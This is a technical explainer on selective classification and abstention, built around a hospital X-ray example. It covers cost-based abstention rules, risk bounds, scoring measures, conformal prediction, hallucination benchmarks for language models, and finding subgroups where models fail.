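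Treating all errors as equally bad is also too crude for collapsed lungs, since missing one is worse than raising a false alarm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss from a review. Suppose a missed collapse is 100 times as bad as a review and a false alarm is 5 times as bad. If a review counts as a loss of 1 and q is the probability of a collapse, the expected loss is 100q for predicting "no collapsed lung" and 5(1 − q) for predicting "collapsed lung". Both exceed 1 when q is between 1% and 80%, so the model abstains in that range. A scan with a 4% chance of collapse passed under the 5% rule but now needs a review, while the model can now report a collapse without review when it is just over 80% confident.

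### Targets instead of costs

Many organisations can't measure the harm of an error and the effort of a review on the same scale. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where any penalty assigned to the handover would be arbitrary. A developer can instead set a maximum selective risk and accept as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make selective risk as low as possible. Setting a minimum coverage suits a radiology department with time for 2,000 reviews a month.

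Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The system accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and abstains on those above it. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, it may have to accept a random share of them.

However, the thresholds can differ a lot. Suppose the hospital replaces Chow's rule with a maximum selective risk of 5%. This limit applies to the average risk of the accepted scans, so it is much weaker than a 5% limit on each scan. The 8,000 confident scans have a selective risk of only 4%, so the system would maximise coverage by also accepting about 275 of the doubtful scans at random, each with a 34% chance of error. This saves 275 reviews but adds about 94 errors, which cost as much as 1,870 reviews.

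Unlike Chow's rule, targets require only a score that ranks the cases correctly, so an overconfident model can meet them without calibration.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The hospital's 4% selective risk is a measurement on one set of scans, and the true rate could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv show how to put an upper bound on it. Suppose a threshold accepts m labelled validation cases, of which k are wrong. The bound is the error rate b at which there would be only a small probability δ of seeing k errors or fewer:

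Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The true selective risk is below b with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of validation cases.

With δ = 5%, 320 errors among 8,000 accepted cases give a bound of about 4.4%. With 32 errors among 800 accepted cases, the measured rate is still 4%, but the bound rises to about 5.3%. A hospital that has promised to stay below 5% could use this threshold with the larger set, but with the smaller one it would have to label more scans or accept fewer. Even a model that made no errors would need 59 accepted validation cases to guarantee a rate below 5%.

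These figures hold for one threshold chosen in advance. If a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the best, its result will partly reflect luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the validation cases by score and runs a binary search, trying a lower threshold if the bound at the current one is below the target and a higher threshold otherwise. With 10,000 labelled cases, the search takes 14 steps, and each step uses δ/14 instead of δ to allow for the repeated attempts. The hospital's bound then rises from 4.4% to 4.6%. With 1,000 labelled cases, 800 of them accepted, it rises from 5.3% to 6.1%.

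The published proof is a sketch that treats the threshold at each step as fixed, although the search uses the same labels to choose the next threshold. It is safer to pick the threshold on one labelled set and compute the bound once on another, which also avoids dividing δ across the search steps.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with δ = 0.1%. One network sorted small photographs into 10 classes with 93.5% accuracy. With a target error rate of 1%, it accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those it accepted. On a harder task with 100 classes, only 21% of images were accepted at a 2% target. The networks are long outdated, but the bound doesn't depend on how the model works. It holds only if new cases come from the same source as the validation set, so it doesn't cover the 200 children's scans. It also applies to the average error rate over all accepted cases,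 and the rate in a subgroup can be much higher.

### Choosing a score

The simplest score is the confidence that the model already computes, known in this field as the maximum softmax probability.

Other scores measure disagreement between predictions. Ensembles compare the predictions of several networks, but each added network takes more computation to train. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with one network by running it repeatedly on the same input with random parts switched off. Rabanser proposes comparing copies of the network saved during a single training run. If the prediction for a scan kept changing between copies, the final prediction is less trustworthy. Rabanser reports state-of-the-art results with this method.

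Developers can also train a model to abstain. A network may have a second output, called a selection head, that estimates whether the main prediction is right. The 2019 method Deep Gamblers adds "abstain" as an extra class and uses a reward setting to control how strongly training favors it. Franc and colleagues train a separate score to predict an existing classifier's loss, which can be done even if the developer can't look inside the classifier.

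None of these methods reliably beats the simplest one, the maximum softmax probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that at 60% coverage on a large collection of photographs, the error rate was about 10% with the maximum softmax probability and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout. The two scores did almost equally well on two sets of smaller photographs. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared scores on 17 language datasets. Most alternatives were slightly better than the maximum softmax probability on familiar data and about equal to it on unfamiliar data, but all the alternatives were worse on text designed to mislead the model.

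The language model in that comparison dates from 2018, so the ranking may not carry over to current models. On one dataset, the model's accuracy was 94% when it predicted one label and 76% when it predicted another. A small add-on program that took the predicted label into account gave one of the largest improvements on that dataset. A more elaborate add-on that processed the entire text did worse than no add-on in nearly every case. Taking the predicted label into account could also help with X-rays, where "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung" predictions often differ greatly in reliability.

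An organisation can also manipulate a confidence score on purpose. Rabanser shows that a developer can make a model report false uncertainty about chosen inputs while keeping its accuracy high, and so deny service to some people while appearing cautious. The proposed defence combines calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. An audit can detect false uncertainty because it would show, for example, that predictions given 60% confidence are right 95% of the time.

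### Comparing scores over all thresholds

A hospital with a fixed threshold can judge its system by coverage and selective risk. Researchers who compare scores for general use want a single number that summarizes performance across all thresholds. They usually plot selective risk against coverage and compute the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. Suppose the hospital ranks its 10,000 scans from most to least confident, and the model gets the top one wrong. Selective risk is 100% at a coverage of one scan and still at least 10% at ten scans. This error adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

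Their alternative, AUGRC, is the area under the curve of generalized risk. One error among 10,000 scans never adds more than 0.01% to generalized risk, however few scans the system accepts. The top error therefore counts only twice as much as one in the middle, simply because it stays among the accepted scans at twice as many thresholds. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)²

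where AUROC_f is the AUROC for ranking right predictions above wrong ones. For the hospital it is 0.767, counting ties as half, so AUGRC is 0.021 + 0.005 = 0.026. Averaged over all possible coverages, 2.6% of scans would end as silent errors. A perfect ordering would give 0.5% and a random one 5%.

The choice of measure affects which methods look best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of them when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In one case, Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better ordering than a score based on Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout still did better on AURC. This was because of a handful of very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

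AUGRC also averages over coverages that a given deployment would never use. A department that can review only 2,000 scans a month, for example, doesn't need to know how the score performs at 10% coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest limiting the area to the relevant range in such cases.

### Sets of answers instead of refusals

Abstention discards any partial information in the model's output. That output might safely rule out 18 of 20 possible diagnoses without distinguishing between the other two. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, outputs a set of diagnoses that grows with the model's uncertainty.

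To build sets that contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, a developer takes n labelled calibration cases and computes, for each one, 1 minus the model's probability for the right diagnosis. The developer sorts these values from smallest to largest and uses the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new scan, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

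If the new scan comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its value is equally likely to fall in any position among theirs. The value is therefore at or below q with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it is, the set contains the right diagnosis. This holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, although a bad model produces large sets.

After temperature scaling, the hospital's model is either 96% or 68% confident in each prediction. The value is 0.04 for a confident prediction that is correct, 0.32 for a doubtful one that is correct, 0.68 for a doubtful one that is wrong and 0.96 for a confident one that is wrong. Since 90% of scans have a value of 0.32 or less and 96.8% have 0.68 or less, q is 0.68 for the hospital's 95% target. Each confident scan then gets one diagnosis, and each doubtful scan gets both. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, giving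 both is the same as abstaining, so the method reproduces the abstention rule. If the target were 97%, q would be 0.96 and every scan would get both diagnoses.

The 95% is an average over new patients and over the possible choices of calibration cases. It isn't the chance that a particular patient's set is right, and it doesn't apply separately to the sets with one diagnosis. At the hospital, 3.2% of all sets are wrong, but 4% of the single-diagnosis sets are, because a set with both diagnoses can't be wrong. With two classes and no empty sets, the guarantee limits generalized risk but not selective risk. If a weaker model gave a single diagnosis for only 40% of scans, a 5% error rate over all sets could mean 12.5% of those diagnoses were wrong.

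### Abstention in language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know the answer, but common grading schemes discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Developers who use such tests to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses more.

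A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p > c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A penalty of 19 would match the hospital's 95% threshold.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1, so its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The first version had 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law and health. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the instructions, which tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Even so, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Of the remaining questions, it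 gave a wrong answer to 81%, which the paper calls its "hallucination rate", and declined or only partly answered the others.

The current version has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The company removed questions that had become too easy or public, so the new rates aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for both the previous Astra model and Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The newer Astra scores higher than its predecessor on the company's overall index but guesses more often.

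A hallucination rate says little about how far to trust an answer that the model does give. That depends on selective risk, which follows approximately from the published figures if every question without a right answer counts as either wrong or declined:

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 88% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 38% | 58% |
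| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 in 2025, but about the same selective risk (the share of given answers that are wrong), because it could answer far fewer questions correctly. The two Gemini models had both low hallucination rates and low selective risk.

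Which of the 2026 models is best depends on how much harm an error does, as in Chow's rule. Claude Opus 5.5 is better than Gemini 4 Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon overtakes Carbon once a wrong answer does roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good. The table can't show whether the Gemini models are better at recognising their own errors or just decline more readily, because it doesn't compare the models at equal coverage.

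Test incentives have improved only partly. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% in its overall index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Its index for models that make decisions includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Multiple choice makes guessing more attractive. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so guessing still gains points on average if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than one-third of a point.

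Developers can have a model abstain whenever a confidence score falls below a threshold, rather than relying on the model to decline on its own. The score can be based on the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence or the agreement among repeated answers. This works only if the score differs between right and wrong answers.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a second model to check the first model's answer. The first model gives an answer with three to five supporting claims. The second accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim. If challenged, the first model must defend the claim or change its answer. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it.

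On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77% coverage with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checking its answers, and 84.2% of the accepted answers were right. The rejected answers were right about 30 percentage points less often, so the check separated good answers from bad ones. But a selective risk of nearly 16% would be far too high for the hospital.

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4 with a smaller checker got 97.6% right at 43% coverage. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so this is about 85 accepted answers with two errors. The true selective risk could be as high as 7% under Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound with δ = 5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, some weaker pairs of models were no more accurate on the answers they accepted than on those they rejected, and were sometimes less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to checkers that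 lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments.

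## Why errors remain after abstention

The hospital's abstention rule sends 2,000 doubtful scans to a radiologist each month and still leaves 320 silent errors. In principle, a better confidence score could have caught all 320 by rating those scans low. Whether such a score can be built depends on why the model was confident about those scans.

### The gap to ideal abstention

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with an ideal one that makes the same predictions but withholds the wrong ones first. If the model is right on a share a of all cases, the ideal rule accepts only right predictions up to a coverage of a. Beyond that it has to accept wrong ones too, and its accuracy at coverage c falls to a/c. The selective-classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the accuracy achieved:

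Δ(c) = min(1, a/c) − (accuracy among accepted cases at coverage c)

At 80% coverage, the hospital's gap is 100% − 96% = 4 percentage points. The table shows the gap at other coverages, assuming the system chooses at random among scans with equal confidence.

| Coverage | Ideal accuracy | Achieved accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| 80% | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| 90% | 100% | 92.7% | 7.3 |
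| 95% | 94.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The average gap over all coverages, which equals the AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at the same accuracy, is about 0.041. A random ordering would have an average gap of −a · ln(a), where a is accuracy. This is 0.095 at 90% accuracy, so the hospital model's confidence removes a little over half of the random gap. At 70% accuracy, the random gap is 0.25. A model can therefore have a larger gap just because it makes more errors, even if its confidence is equally informative.

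Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

- **Label noise:** Some images don't settle the diagnosis, so even the best possible prediction is sometimes wrong.
- **A limited model:** The model may be too simple to recognise a collapse that an expert would see.
- **Wrong ordering:** The model may be more confident in some wrong predictions than in some right ones.
- **Sampling error:** Developers measure accuracy and choose thresholds on a finite set of cases. Halving this error takes about four times as many labels.
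- **Optimization and shift:** Training may stop short of the best settings, and new data may differ from the old.

The paper's main theorem turns the first three into an upper bound on the gap. Suppose the label is either 0 or 1. Let η(x) be the chance that it is 1 for input x, and let η_h(x) be the chance that the model's prediction is right. The printed bound is

Δ(c) ≤ E[1 − max(η, 1 − η)] + E[|η_h − η|] + ordering loss,

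where both averages are over the accepted cases. The first term stands for label noise and the second for the limits of the model.

This bound is wrong. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.4 for every input, and the model always predicts 1. Its accuracy is 40% at any coverage. At 40% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100%, so the gap is 0.6. The label-noise term is 0.4, the ordering loss is zero because all cases are equally likely to be right, and the middle term is also zero. The printed terms therefore add up to 0.4, which is less than the gap.

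The problem is the middle term, which is zero whenever the model predicts 1, however bad the prediction is, because η_h and η are then equal. Replacing it with max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, the shortfall from the best possible prediction, gives 0.2 and brings the total to 0.6. But the first two terms then always add up to the whole selective risk, so the bound holds automatically, even without the ordering term, and is of little use for identifying where the gap comes from.

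An exact split is more useful. Imagine ranking all cases by η_h, the true chance that the prediction is right, and accepting the top share c. Then

gap = (accuracy with this ranking − achieved accuracy) + (ideal accuracy − accuracy with this ranking).

The first part is the ordering loss, which a better score could remove. The second part would remain even with a perfect score.

The hospital's 4 points could belong entirely to either part. If a good enough reader could settle every diagnosis from the image, then the image determines whether each prediction is right, and a perfect confidence score would catch all 320 errors. If instead every confident scan has a 4% chance of error and every doubtful scan a 34% chance, and no reader of the image could reduce either, the ordering is already perfect. The radiology department could roughly estimate the split by having several radiologists reread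 the 320 scans and counting the errors they consistently recognise from the image towards the ordering loss.

### What recalibration and ensembles change

Many calibration methods can't reduce the ordering loss at a fixed coverage because they keep the scans in the same order of confidence. The 8,000 most confident scans stay the same after temperature scaling, so a department that reviews the other 2,000 each month still accepts the same 320 errors. Recalibration matters when the threshold is a fixed confidence, as in Chow's rule, because it then changes the coverage.

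Some methods even lose information about the order. Histogram binning gives every scan in a bin the same confidence, so a department that wanted only 5,000 of the 8,000 confident scans would have to pick them at random. Rabanser had listed a form of binning as a way to improve the ordering, but advised against binning in the later paper with Papernot because it loses this information.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs ranked by confidence. Suppose a model chooses among three diagnoses, and its raw scores are −2, −3 and −3 for scan A and 0, −0.1 and −3 for scan B. Its confidence is 57.6% on A and 51.2% on B. At a temperature of 3, these become 41.1% and 42.8%, so B now ranks above A. The higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. On A, both lower-scoring diagnoses gain on the top one, while on B only one has much to gain because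 the other was already almost level.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two confidences coincide only at isolated temperatures. But the order stays reversed over a whole range of temperatures beyond the crossing, so the argument doesn't establish that swaps are rare. The measurements are better evidence. On small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap barely moved:

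| Network | Plain confidence | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.142 to 0.008 but the gap by only 0.001. Ensembles reduced the gap by 16–24%, because images on which the networks disagree move down the list. Self-adaptive training, which corrects doubtful labels as training proceeds, had a smaller effect, leaving gaps of 0.081, 0.028 and 0.028.

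An ensemble also changes the predictions, so some of its advantage may come from higher accuracy. *Towards Better Selective Classification*, an earlier study, found the same problem in networks with a separate selection head or an extra "abstain" class. Their good results came from a better underlying classifier, and that classifier's own scores were a better basis for abstaining than the added head or class.

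The same caution applies to model size. Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose from 59.6% with 4 billion parameters to 74.5% with 12 billion, and the average gap fell from 0.107 to 0.082. Random orderings at those accuracies would have gaps of 0.31 and 0.22. The gap was about 35% of the random figure for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one, so although the larger model made fewer errors, its confidence was no better at distinguishing them from correct answers.

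Rabanser and Papernot provide further evidence that ensembles improve the ordering. They trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features, then compared it with the classifier's own confidence. On the 100-class photographs and a set of car photographs, the small network's advantage over a single classifier grew considerably during training. It gained little over an ensemble, which suggests that the ensemble's confidence already contained most of the available information. The paper also uses this advantage to derive a bound on the ordering loss, but the bound doesn't follow because the proof omits a factor of 1/c, where c is the coverage (the factor is 1.25 at 80% coverage and 10 at 10%).

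### When the errors fall on one group

Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 adult patients have a collapsed lung but no chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. Most patients with a collapsed lung in the training data already had a drain, so the model partly learned to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. It misses 200 of these 500 patients.

The abstention rule accepts 400 of these patients' scans, including 160 of the misses. These accepted scans are the confident ones whose overconfidence didn't show up in the ECE. The group makes up 5% of patients but accounts for half of the 320 silent errors. These patients also need a diagnosis most, because nobody has treated them yet.

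Abstention leaves accuracy at 60% for this group but raises it from 91.6% to 97.9% for everyone else. Checking how often the rule abstains would not reveal this difference, because it accepts 80% of cases in both groups.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found similar patterns in real data (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). They trained classifiers on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature often accompanies the correct label. They divided the cases into groups by label and feature, without showing the groups to the models, and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

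| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as abstention rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
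| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | How one sentence bears on the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Abstention improved average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, however, the more confident the model was about someone in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. Using Monte Carlo dropout instead of the model's plain confidence to decide when to abstain gave similar results.

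The explanation uses the margin, which combines confidence and correctness in one number. With two classes and a probability p for the predicted class, Jones and colleagues define confidence as ½ · ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 50% and 2.3 at p = 99%. The margin is this number if the prediction is right and minus this number if it is wrong. A rule with threshold τ abstains when the margin lies between −τ and τ, so

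selective accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Suppose the margins in a large group follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Raising the threshold from zero to τ = 1 increases the model's accuracy on the cases it accepts from 84% to 96%. In a small group with the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.5, the same change lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. The higher threshold removes the cases near zero and leaves the two tails, and in the small group the tail of confident errors is much larger than the tail of confident correct answers.

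Jones and colleagues prove that when a group's margins follow any of a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, abstention steadily improves the group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50% at full coverage, and steadily worsens it otherwise. CelebA's worst group started below 50%. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50%, but their margins had a longer tail of confident errors, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

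A group can also fall behind while its own accuracy improves. To measure this, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference, which accepts as many right and wrong predictions as the real rule but draws them at random from all groups. At the hospital, the real rule accepts 7,680 of the 9,000 right predictions and 320 of the 1,000 wrong ones. At the same rates, the reference would accept 256 right predictions and 64 wrong ones for the 500 patients without a drain, an accuracy of 80%. Under the real rule, accuracy for these patients is 60%. On the real datasets, the classifiers also did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group.

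It is hard for a group to match the reference when its error rate before abstention is much higher than that of other groups. The patients without a drain have an error rate of 40%, compared with 8.4% for everyone else. Jones and colleagues derive a condition for matching the reference, which here requires scans with confidence close to 50% to be at least 4.75 times as common in this group as among other patients. There is no reason to expect a model that relies on the drain to be less confident about these patients in particular.

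The remedy they tested changes the training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a model can do well by neglecting a small group. Group-robust training, known as group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max over groups g of E[loss | g]

Models trained this way had similar accuracies and margin distributions across groups. Abstention then raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at about the same rate as the reference, although small differences remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

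This remedy needs a group label for every training example, though not for new cases. The hospital would have to record which training X-rays show a drain, which it would do only if it already knew that drains mattered.

The classifiers in that study are now outdated, but the problem has reappeared in models that learn from images and captions. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three such models from 2021 to 2023, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. On Waterbirds at a target coverage of 80%, OpenAI's CLIP had a 28.1% error rate on the worst group, compared with 22.7% for the group-agnostic reference. The worst group did clearly worse than the reference in five of six combinations of model and text descriptions.

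Their results also agree with the 50% rule. With descriptions of individual bird species, CLIP's error rate on the worst group fell from 30.6% to 24.0% as the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%. With the cruder descriptions "waterbird" and "landbird", it rose from 57.2% to 60.8%. The error rate of a second version of CLIP, trained on public data, rose from 73.0% to 78.6%.

Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds to see what the model's confidence depended on. Switching between land and water changed the margin 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. High confidence partly reflected a match between the bird and its background, much as the hospital model's confidence partly reflects whether a drain is present.

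Changing the score is not a general solution. Sahoo and colleagues replaced the difference between the two highest raw scores with the highest raw score alone. On Waterbirds, this reduced the gap between overall coverage and that of the least-covered group from 13 to 22 points to 4 to 6 points, but raised selective risk by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a set of photographs in 60 categories and six contexts, the same change raised the worst context's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For OpenAI's CLIP, adding random noise to the original score would have been a better way to even out coverage on NICO++.

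Uneven coverage can itself cause harm, for example if a review delays treatment. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when a model is most uncertain about under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers usually check fairness only for broad groups, which can hide the effect on small ones. Coverage alone is a poor test, since equal coverage in the hospital's case concealed a 38-point difference in accuracy.

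### Abstention after a distribution shift

According to *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, most earlier work on abstention assumed that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. The paper broadens the task so that an abstention rule must also handle altered images and inputs from unknown classes.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap on CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. The average gap was 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 at the highest strength. Part of this increase comes from lower accuracy, but the ordering also got worse. A random ordering has an average gap of at most 0.37 at any accuracy, so the gap on the most damaged images was at least 29% of what a random ordering would give. On clean images it was about 8%, assuming the 95% accuracy typical for that network.

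Artificial damage may not resemble the changes that hospitals see. Camelyon17, the set of cancer-detection slides from an unfamiliar hospital system, is a more realistic test. Accuracy among accepted predictions again moved further below the ideal, so the problem isn't confined to artificial distortions. One dataset can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Such a failure may go unnoticed in daily operation. If a new scanner lowered the model's accuracy on confident scans from 96% to 90% without affecting its confidence, silent errors would rise from 320 to 800 a month, but coverage would stay at 80% and the radiologists would still receive 2,000 scans. Rabanser and Papernot therefore recommend combining abstention with shift detection or with scores that are more reliable under shift. The usual guarantees for abstention assume that new cases come from the same source as the validation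 set, so they don't cover inputs chosen by an adversary, who can search for cases on which the model is wrong and confident.

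## Finding subgroups where the model fails

Like the hospital's model, a real one has done worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then recorded which test images showed one. The network's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated.

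That network is long outdated, but other models have learned the same shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used an automatic search on two chest X-ray collections and traced much of a known performance gap between men and women to chest drains, which were more common in one sex than the other. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers balanced the data for drains, but some gap may still exist, so other causes could also contribute.

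Searching by eye for subgroups where the model performs poorly is slow and depends on the reviewer recognising the pattern. Another option is to list subgroups in advance and label which cases belong to each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture model, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. However, this method can't test a subgroup that nobody has thought of.

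Slice discovery automates the search. It starts from a model and a set of labelled cases that the model did not train on, and returns a few groups S for which

error rate in S − overall error rate > τ,

where τ is the smallest gap worth acting on. Each group must also be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person can describe. Without this condition the task is trivial. The hospital could put its 1,000 errors into one group with a 100% error rate and learn nothing about what they have in common.

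Even a crude search can help find these subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the collapsed-lung scans by the similarity of the network's internal features, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the scans in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same method failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where the known subgroups were spread almost evenly between the two clusters.

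### Searching a table of features

If a hospital records features such as age, sex and scanner type for each scan, a program can combine them into candidate groups. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe SliceFinder, which defines a slice by one or more conditions joined by "and", such as "collapsed lung and no drain". It compares the average loss in the slice with the average loss on all other cases. A t-test checks whether chance could explain the difference, and the effect size measures how large it is:

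φ = √2 · (L_S − L_rest) / √(V_S + V_rest)

Here L is the average loss and V is the variance of the loss. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. SliceFinder requires a slice to pass tests of both effect size and statistical significance, because in a large dataset even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

If each error counts as a loss of 1, the hospital's 500 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain have an average loss of 0.40, compared with 0.084 for everyone else. The variances are 0.24 and 0.077, so the effect size is 0.79.

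SliceFinder starts with single conditions and adds one at a time. Once a slice qualifies, SliceFinder doesn't examine narrower slices inside it. This keeps the results short but can hide a narrower slice where the errors are concentrated. Suppose another 500 patients have both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the model misses only 25 of them. The slice "collapsed lung" then has 1,000 patients, a 22.5% error rate and an effect size of 0.39. With a minimum effect size of 0.3, SliceFinder would report this slice without checking whether the error rate differs between patients with and without drains.

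Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, make the same criticism and rank slices by a score instead:

score = α · (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / n_S − 1)

Here e_S is the error rate in the slice, e is the overall error rate, n_S is the number of cases in the slice and n is the total. The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. With a weight α of 0.95, the 500 patients without a drain score

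0.95 × (0.40/0.10 − 1) − 0.05 × (10,000/500 − 1) = 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.90.

A slice of 20 patients with a 60% error rate scores 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 499 = −20.2. SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero and, by default, contain at least 1% of the cases (here, 100 patients), so it would reject this slice on both grounds.

The weight α can determine whether the search finds anything. At α = 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, the 500 patients would score −8 and SliceLine would not report them. Their score is positive only if α is above about 0.86, so a developer worried about groups of this size has to raise α.

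Unlike SliceFinder, SliceLine guarantees that it finds the highest-scoring slices. It can do this without checking every combination of conditions because adding a condition never increases a slice's size or its number of errors. If a slice of 90 patients is below the minimum size, for example, SliceLine can skip every narrower slice within it. It also calculates the best score that any narrower slice could reach, and skips those that can't rank among the highest.

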